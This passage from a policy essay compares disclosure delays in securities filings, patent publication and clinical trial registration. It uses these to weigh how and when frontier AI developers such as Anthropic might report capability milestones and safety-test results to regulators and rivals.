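Rivals would wait longer under the change. If an event is equally likely on any day in the first half of the year and the company reports on the last permitted day, rivals wait between 40 and 131 days under quarterly reporting, with an average of about 86. Under half-yearly reporting, they would wait up to 222 days, with an average of 131. Many companies might keep announcing quarterly results anyway, because investors expect them.

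### What two developers told investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its offering document. The public version followed on October 26. For those 21 weeks, SEC officials could question the company about a draft that its competitors couldn't read. The SEC allows this as long as the company publishes the document at least 15 days before it starts pitching to investors.

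Once the document was public, rivals could learn a lot from it about Anthropic's finances and computing capacity. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes an update that the company filed on November 2. Third-quarter revenue was $16,956 million, more than twelve times that of a year earlier. But Anthropic had an operating loss, partly because it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which cost much more than long-term ones. A competitor could conclude that Anthropic ran short of chips over the summer and paid a premium to get them. Rivals could read the update 33 days after the quarter ended.

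The update also filled in a total that the October version had left blank. Anthropic had promised to spend about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure. But the total doesn't show how much capacity arrives in any particular year. Spread evenly over the two decades that Rijo mentions, it comes to about $45 billion a year, not much more than Anthropic was already spending.

A competitor's filing had already revealed some of Anthropic's arrangements. In May, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 to use xAI's data centers, and that either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice (Engadget, *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public*). The companies had announced the deal but not its price. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also recast the company's past accounts to include xAI, a laboratory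 that had never had to publish its results. Particle News puts xAI's operating loss for 2025 at about $6.4 billion and its capital spending at about $12.7 billion.

Companies can also reveal information by removing it from a later draft of a filing. An earlier draft of SpaceX's IPO filing put the cost of the first two clusters at its Colossus II site at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. The later version left this out. Anyone who had both drafts learned the figure and could guess that the company had decided against disclosing it.

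OpenAI's share offering, by contrast, is not expected until 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Until then, OpenAI can read its rivals' accounts without publishing its own.

### Three versions of a warning

Anthropic's S-1 filing with the SEC devotes 90 pages to risk (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Competitors learned little from that warning, because Anthropic has been saying the same thing for years. Lawyers also tend to list every risk they can think of, since leaving one out could lead to a lawsuit.

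A few sentences that changed between versions, traced in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), were far more informative. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had already occurred. It also said it might "imminently" reach a threshold in its safety policy that concerns AI doubling the speed at which Anthropic's models improve. On November 10 it said it had decided that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

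Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Perhaps the most important public news that autumn about the pace of Anthropic's research came out because of rules written for investors, and no AI law had required it.

It was also a natural experiment in threshold-only reporting, because rivals learned that a speedup was expected without seeing the numbers behind that expectation. Zinner points out that the filing names no future model and gives no date or size for the speedup. Anthropic had also redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's public assessment.

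Rivals probably learned little about the current pace from the yes. Five days earlier, METR had published its own calculation that figures in Anthropic's unredacted August report implied a speedup of 1.97 times, just short of doubling, so a careful reader already knew that Anthropic was close to the threshold. Rivals did learn that Anthropic expected to stay on this path, which is the kind of news most likely to worry a competitor.

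Documents written for investors can also reveal a company's intentions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October version as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails, and that it won't slow down alone. A rival hoping for mutual restraint would want to know that last point, and could give it more weight than a blog post because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. But a prospectus is also partly an advertisement. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) notes that skeptics may dismiss the talk of self-improving models as marketing, while Mowshowitz thinks the document plays down the danger.

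### Do rivals read the filings?

Companies read their rivals' SEC filings. In *Information Flows among Rivals and Corporate Investment* (2020), Darren Bernard, Terrence Blackburne and Jacob Thornock matched internet addresses in the logs of EDGAR, the SEC's public database, to listed companies to see which had downloaded which competitors' filings. Companies read more about their rivals when they had better opportunities to invest. This reading predicted how much they later invested, including in mergers and acquisitions, and how they positioned their products against their rivals'.

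The study shows that investors aren't the only ones who use these documents, but it can't fully separate cause from effect, since a company that has already decided to expand will naturally look up its competitors.

*Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, by Matthias Breuer, Christian Leuz and Steven Vanhaverbeke, comes closer to measuring an effect. European rules exempt small companies from some financial reporting. The size limits are fixed but company sizes vary, so the rules cover a larger share of companies in some industries and countries than in others. Breuer and colleagues compared innovation across these industries and countries. They also studied a German reform of the mid-2000s, when the government began to enforce private companies' duty to publish accounts. Most companies had ignored that duty until then, but nearly all complied once it was enforced.

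In both comparisons, fewer companies innovated when they had to publish their accounts. Competitors, suppliers and customers gained from the extra information, but not enough to make up for the loss. Innovation also became more concentrated in a few large companies.

This isn't obviously bad for AI. A regulator worried about a race might accept somewhat less innovation, and the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests that fewer competitors would lower the risk. But the frontier is already very concentrated, and the companies in the European study were mostly ordinary private firms with far lower public profiles than AI developers. Their accounts may have been the only good source on them, whereas rivals can learn about a frontier developer by using its products.

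### Eighteen months of secrecy

Patent offices generally publish an application 18 months after the inventor first files it, whether or not they have granted the patent. The United States long kept applications secret until it granted the patent, which often took years. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 applied the 18-month rule to applications filed on or after November 29, 2000, but inventors who seek protection only in the United States can still opt out.

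Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu used this change as a natural experiment in *Patent Publication and Innovation* (2023). For most US patents, the law brought publication forward by about two years. European applications already became public after 18 months, so Hegde and colleagues could compare each US patent with its European "twin", a patent on the same invention that the law didn't affect.

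Earlier publication led other inventors to build on US patents sooner and more often, judging by citations in later patents. Duplication also seems to have fallen. Very similar patents came to overlap less, while related but more distant ones overlapped more, and inventors abandoned fewer applications. These changes would be expected if inventors learned in time that someone else had already solved a problem and moved on to a neighboring one.

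Investment also rose. Companies in fields where patents took longer to grant had the most to gain from the new rule, and a company whose delays were one standard deviation longer raised its research spending by 4% after the law changed. So the rule doesn't seem to have discouraged research, although it revealed companies' work to competitors earlier.

Patents come with a legal right, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of the European one. Rivals can read the application and build on its ideas, but if the office grants the patent, they can't copy the invention without permission until the patent expires. A company gets no such protection for a profitable idea revealed by its published accounts, nor does an AI developer for a training method or test score it publishes.

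### When a lead lasts only months

By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best released closed ones in early December 2026. Suppose a developer has a lead of that length, something happens inside the company on a random day, and the company reports it on the last day allowed. How likely are rivals to hear of it before the 93 days are up?

| Rule | Delay before rivals can read it | Chance that they hear within 93 days |
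|---|---|---|
| Report on a listed event | 4 business days | 100% |
| Quarterly report | 40 to 131 days | 58% |
| Half-yearly report, as proposed | 40 to 222 days | 29% |
| Patent application | About 18 months | 0% |

A delay of 18 months would make almost any AI disclosure harmless to the developer. If algorithms keep becoming six times as efficient each year, a competitor could match the model by then with about a fifteenth of the original compute. But the disclosure would be nearly useless to a rival that wanted to check whether its competitors were holding back, and rather out of date for everyone else.

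The findings on duplication may apply better to AI, at least for safety work. If one laboratory discovers that a monitoring method doesn't work, others can save months by hearing early, and they learn little about who is ahead. In capability research this saving would be a drawback, because laboratories that stopped repeating each other's failures would all advance faster.

The four-day event report is the most useful securities rule for AI developers to copy if they want to pace each other, because it is quick and can be very short. The list of events that trigger a report would have to change, since a listed company can now finish a model far ahead of its rivals' and use it for its own research without having to file one. A materiality test wouldn't reliably require a report either. In the example of the invented company, the same model was plainly material to a developer earning $10 billion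 but barely affected the accounts of one earning $400 billion, although it would be equally dangerous at either company and equally interesting to their rivals.

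## Clinical trial registration and the dispute over delay

Between 2004 and 2006, drug companies argued that publishing a clinical trial's details when it began would let competitors copy their research. They wanted to withhold up to five facts about some trials, in many cases until regulators had approved the drug. The World Health Organization (WHO) refused, but later American and European laws allowed some delays. This dispute is probably the closest precedent for delayed AI reporting, and we now have about twenty years of evidence on what followed.

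### How registration became compulsory

A company that runs ten trials and publishes only the best three can make a weak drug look good. If every trial is on a public list before anyone knows its result, outsiders can see which results are missing. Doctors had called for such lists since the 1970s, but registration stayed incomplete until a scandal over the antidepressant Paxil.

*Registering transparency* (Fernández-González, 2023) traces that scandal to a trial in young people that ran from 1994 to 1998. An internal company memo warned that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that the trial hadn't shown the drug to work. The article published in 2001 called the drug effective and well tolerated, although one of its tables included data on suicide risk. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), for fraud.

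Three months later the editors of 11 medical journals, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that they would consider publishing a trial only if its researchers had registered it publicly by the time the first patient enrolled. The rule covered trials starting after July 1, 2005, and trials already under way had to be registered by September 13. No law required this, but companies want their trials in leading journals because doctors read them. The number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, rose 73% in the rush to meet the deadline, according to Cancer World's *A trial of strength* (2006).

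In *Clinical Trial Registration*, the ICMJE editors expected companies to object that registration would destroy their "competitive edge". They argued that greater public confidence would make up for the drawbacks of disclosure.

### Five fields out of twenty

In April 2005 a WHO meeting settled on a minimum of 20 items for each trial, and the journal editors adopted the list in May, as De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) explain in *Update on Trials Registration*. Companies broadly accepted 15 of the items. They wanted to be able to delay the other five when they considered them sensitive:

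| Field | What a rival might learn | What other readers lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific title | The drug, the disease and the aim | A clear statement of what the trial is about |
| Intervention | Which drug the company is testing | Any way to search for trials of that drug |
| Target sample size | How much the company is investing | A way to judge how reliable the result will be |
| Primary outcome | How the company plans to prove the drug works | A check on whether it later changed its test of success |
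| Key secondary outcomes | Other benefits the company hopes to claim | A way to see whether anyone looked for a particular harm |

Krleža-Jerić (2005) points out in *Clinical Trial Registration* that half of the 20 items are identifiers and administrative details. Without the five disputed items, a registry entry would describe a trial only by its brief title, the disease, who could join, the type of study and whether it was recruiting. A reader could learn that a company was testing something on breast cancer patients, but not which treatment it was testing.

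In May 2005 Merck was already hiding the drug's name in 120 of its 132 registered trials, using a phrase such as "investigational drug" instead. The editors then said they would reject such entries. By October, according to Cancer World, Merck had named the drug in all 52 of its new trials and all but one of the old ones, while GSK still withheld the name in 20% of its trials and Pfizer in 10%. Merck's quick change suggests that much of its secrecy had been habit rather than commercial necessity.

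### The arguments over copying

Alan Breier of Eli Lilly gave the companies' best example at a workshop in June 2005, recorded in the National Academies' *Content of a Clinical Trial Registry*. A drug was starting six years of final-stage trials that would cost more than $100 million. Breier argued that publishing the whole plan at the start would let another company copy it and perhaps reach the market first, without helping patients, who couldn't get a prescription for six years.

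The biotechnology trade group BIO (2005) added that the five fields could show competitors what a company was targeting. It also worried that registering a trial of a new use for a drug might count as an earlier publication and prevent the company from patenting that use later. FDAnews' *GSK Official Supports 'Lockbox' Approach to Publishing Trial Data* reports that Ronald Krall of GSK was concerned about dates and patient numbers as well as new compounds, because together they reveal a company's development strategy and marketing timetable. A dated notice of a large AI training run would raise much the same concern.

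Jeffrey Drazen, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, replied at the workshop that a rival who copied a trial couldn't get the answer any faster and so "will always be behind". Patty Delaney, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official who had taken part in a trial, said the information wasn't secret anyway, because patients learn what a trial is testing before they consent and discuss it online. Deborah Zarin, the director of ClinicalTrials.gov, defended registering secondary outcomes. Without that, outsiders couldn't find out how many Paxil trials had looked for suicidal behavior if researchers had measured it only as a secondary outcome.

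Alfred Sandrock of the biotechnology company Biogen Idec suggested putting less detail in the sensitive field. A company could register its outcome as the change in brain shrinkage over 12 months, measured by MRI, without explaining how it would make and analyze the scans. Doctors would know what the trial measured, but a competitor couldn't easily repeat it. This looks like a better way to withhold detail than an entry that says "investigational drug".

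### The lockbox

The main compromise was a "lockbox", in which a company would deposit the sensitive fields when the trial began and the public would see them later. In Krall's version, journal editors would receive them at the start and everyone else after the drug's approval. The *Joint Position on the Disclosure of Clinical Trial Information* (2005), issued by the industry associations EFPIA, IFPMA, JPMA and PhRMA, offered to explore a private repository run by a third party.

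A lockbox can prove that a company didn't change its measure of success after seeing the data, but it doesn't help people who need the information before the box opens. Patient representatives at the workshop were generally open to limited secrecy. Harold Sox, editor of *Annals of Internal Medicine*, thought six years was too long a wait for researchers who summarize the evidence on a treatment and need to know which trials are still running. Krleža-Jerić noted that somebody would also have to decide which requests for secrecy were justified and when each one should end.

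In early 2006 the WHO seemed ready to accept a delay in disclosure of six months or a year. It asked critics for precise examples of how disclosure could hurt them. Davina Ghersi, a researcher quoted in Humphreys's *Clinical trials initiative*, said none of them could give a concrete case. On May 19 the WHO announced that all 20 items should become public at registration, before a trial recruits anyone, even for the earliest trials (Fleck, *No delayed disclosure for registration of clinical trials*).

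The WHO team gave three reasons in *The Lancet*, quoted in the blog post *WHO Calls for Transparency in Clinical Research* (2006). Companies differed so much in what they disclosed that it was hard to tell what was truly sensitive. Commercial intelligence services and trial participants often supplied the same information. There was also no convincing evidence that disclosure harmed competition.

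Roche's experience gives the last reason some support. The company said it had always named the drugs it registered, and nobody pointed to any harm it had suffered. Without such an example, the reason may seem weak, because a company that had kept its plans secret couldn't yet have suffered from publishing them.

The WHO's policy was voluntary, and the industry never fully accepted it. The EFPIA, IFPMA, JPMA and PhRMA's *Joint Position on the Disclosure of Clinical Trial Information* (2009) accepted all 20 items as the normal rule but still claimed the right to delay the same five, in exceptional cases, until a drug's first approval. GSK had gone further by March 2006, when it planned to disclose all 20 items and saw no need for a lockbox, according to Krleža-Jerić's *Author's Reply* (2006). In the survey *Do trialists endorse clinical trial registration?*, 53% of researchers who ran trials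 opposed any delay for the five fields and 31% supported it.

### What the later laws allow

A 2007 US law required registration of most drug and device trials beyond the earliest stage. It also required reporting of results, but at first only for products the FDA had approved. The National Institutes of Health's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016) extended the reporting requirement to unapproved products, partly so that researchers wouldn't repeat unsuccessful or unsafe trials.

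Under current federal regulations (eCFR), a company must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first volunteer. For a drug trial, the government then has 30 days to publish the entry. Results are due a year after researchers collect the last data on the primary outcome.

A company can postpone the results by certifying that it is still developing an unapproved product and is seeking, or may seek, approval. It must then report them within 30 days of approval or two years of certifying, whichever comes first. A company that has abandoned a drug can't honestly certify this, so it must report the failure within the year. The rule therefore protects projects that still have commercial value while making companies disclose the failures that other researchers most need to know about.

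Makers of new devices got something close to the lockbox the WHO had refused. They must register their trials on time, but the government doesn't publish the entry until the FDA approves or clears the device, unless the company agrees to earlier publication.

Suppose a trial enrolls its first patient on January 1, 2027, collects its last data on January 1, 2030, and leads to approval and sale on January 1, 2032. The rules give very different dates:

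| Rule | Rivals can read the main details | Results due |
|---|---|---|
| Industry position of 2009, for a sensitive trial | January 2032 | January 2033 |
| WHO policy of 2006 | By January 1, 2027 | No date set |
| US rule for a drug | By February 21, 2027 | January 2031, or January 2032 with a certificate |
| US rule for a new device | January 2032 | Same as for a drug |

The European Union first tried longer delays, then largely gave them up. Its Clinical Trials Regulation began to apply in January 2022, and companies could defer publishing some documents in its public database for up to seven years after a trial ended. In October 2023 the European Medicines Agency adopted simpler rules, which took effect in June 2024. They abolished deferrals, although companies can still publish details of some early trials later. The agency also cut the number of documents that become public, in effect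 choosing to publish less information but sooner.

### Who reports late

Many researchers have missed the deadlines for reporting results. In a 2015 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Anderson and colleagues examined 13,327 trials that the 2007 act probably covered. Only 13% had reported results within a year of finishing, and 38% had done so by September 2013, though some had a legal reason to wait. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that of 4,209 trials due to report under the stricter 2016 rule, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all.

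Competitive secrecy doesn't seem to be the main cause of missing results, because companies comply better than universities and hospitals. In a 2018 study of the EU's older trial register, Goldacre and colleagues found results for 68% of the trials that companies had sponsored, but only 11% of the others. Weak enforcement is a likelier explanation. The FDA can seek fines of more than $10,000 a day, but it didn't send its first formal notice of noncompliance until 2021.

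### Did the predicted harm appear?

Nobody seems to have documented the copying that drug companies predicted. The guideline *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* still treats the WHO's list, including the disputed fields, as the minimum for full registration. The number of trials registered each year rose from 3,294 in 2004 to 23,384 in 2013, according to Viergever (2015). But the growth came partly from researchers registering trials they would have run anyway, and any trials that companies decided not to start for fear of rivals would not appear in the count.

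Rivals react to each other's news, though not always by speeding up. In *Trials and Terminations* (2021), the economist Joshua Krieger compared drug companies that learned a competitor's project had failed with companies that had no such news. Those that saw a failure became more than twice as likely to drop their own project if the failed drug had been for the same disease and used the same technology. A competitor's exit leaves more of the market for the remaining companies, but they evidently gave more weight to the sign that the technology might not work.

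An invented example shows how this can happen. Two companies are testing drugs that rely on the same biological mechanism, which has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is, each drug has a separate 60% chance of success, and if it isn't, both fail. Success is worth $500 million to a company alone in the market and $300 million to each if they share it. Before any news, a company can expect

0.18 × $300 million + 0.12 × $500 million = $114 million,

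which justifies a $100 million trial. If the other drug fails, the chance that the mechanism is sound drops to 29% and the company's own chance of success to 17%. Its trial is now worth only about $86 million, even though it would have the market to itself, so it should stop.

Krieger's study covers failures, which companies may announce outside any registry. It doesn't show how rivals respond when they learn that a promising trial has begun, which was the companies' concern in 2005.

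### What AI rules could borrow

The apparent lack of harm in medicine is only weak evidence that early disclosure would be safe in AI. Drug companies feared losing sales, while the worry about AI is that rivals will cut their own safety tests. A drug company can't reach the market sooner by skipping trials, because regulators won't approve a drug without them, but most AI developers can release a model without anyone's approval.

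Drug companies also usually patent a compound before testing it on people, a protection that most AI training methods lack. Drazen's reply that a copier will always be behind depends on trials taking years. BIO put the average development time for a biotechnology product at 15 years, whereas the invented AI company trained its model in 139 days.

A trial also has a clear start, when the first volunteer enrolls, and a protocol, which is a written plan of what the researchers will measure. AI developers, by contrast, restart training runs, change the data partway through and keep improving a model for months, usually without a single hypothesis to test.

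Safety testing is a better match for trial registration. Before testing a model, a developer could register which tests it will run and what results it would consider dangerous, so that it could not later report only the tests that went well. A developer could still register only easy tests, so a regulator would have to set a minimum set of tests.

The lockbox also makes more sense for AI models than it did for drugs. Patients and doctors needed to know about trials while they were running, but an unreleased model has no customers. The invented company, which finishes training on July 18, 2027, could register its tests with a regulator that day and send the results before its engineers start using the model on August 2. The public would see both on December 1, when the first customers get access. But companies that want to pace each other would need another source of prompt news.

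As in the US drug rule, the delay would need a final date, or a company could use a model internally for years without publishing anything. Lawmakers shouldn't set that date just by shortening the medical deadlines in proportion. The longest delay for drug results is three years, a fifth of the 15 years that BIO mentions. A fifth of the year between the AI company's plan and its general release is 73 days. Counted from the end of training, that delay would end on September 29, two months before any customer had access, when the news would be most likely to make a rival rush. A one-year limit would prevent that early disclosure in this case and still make the company disclose a model it never released.

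Without waiting for any release, a regulator could publish the share of all developers' registered tests that had results submitted on time. DeVito and colleagues could measure lateness only because the trial registry showed which results were missing. There is no public list of the confidential summaries due in California, so outsiders can't check whether they arrive on time.
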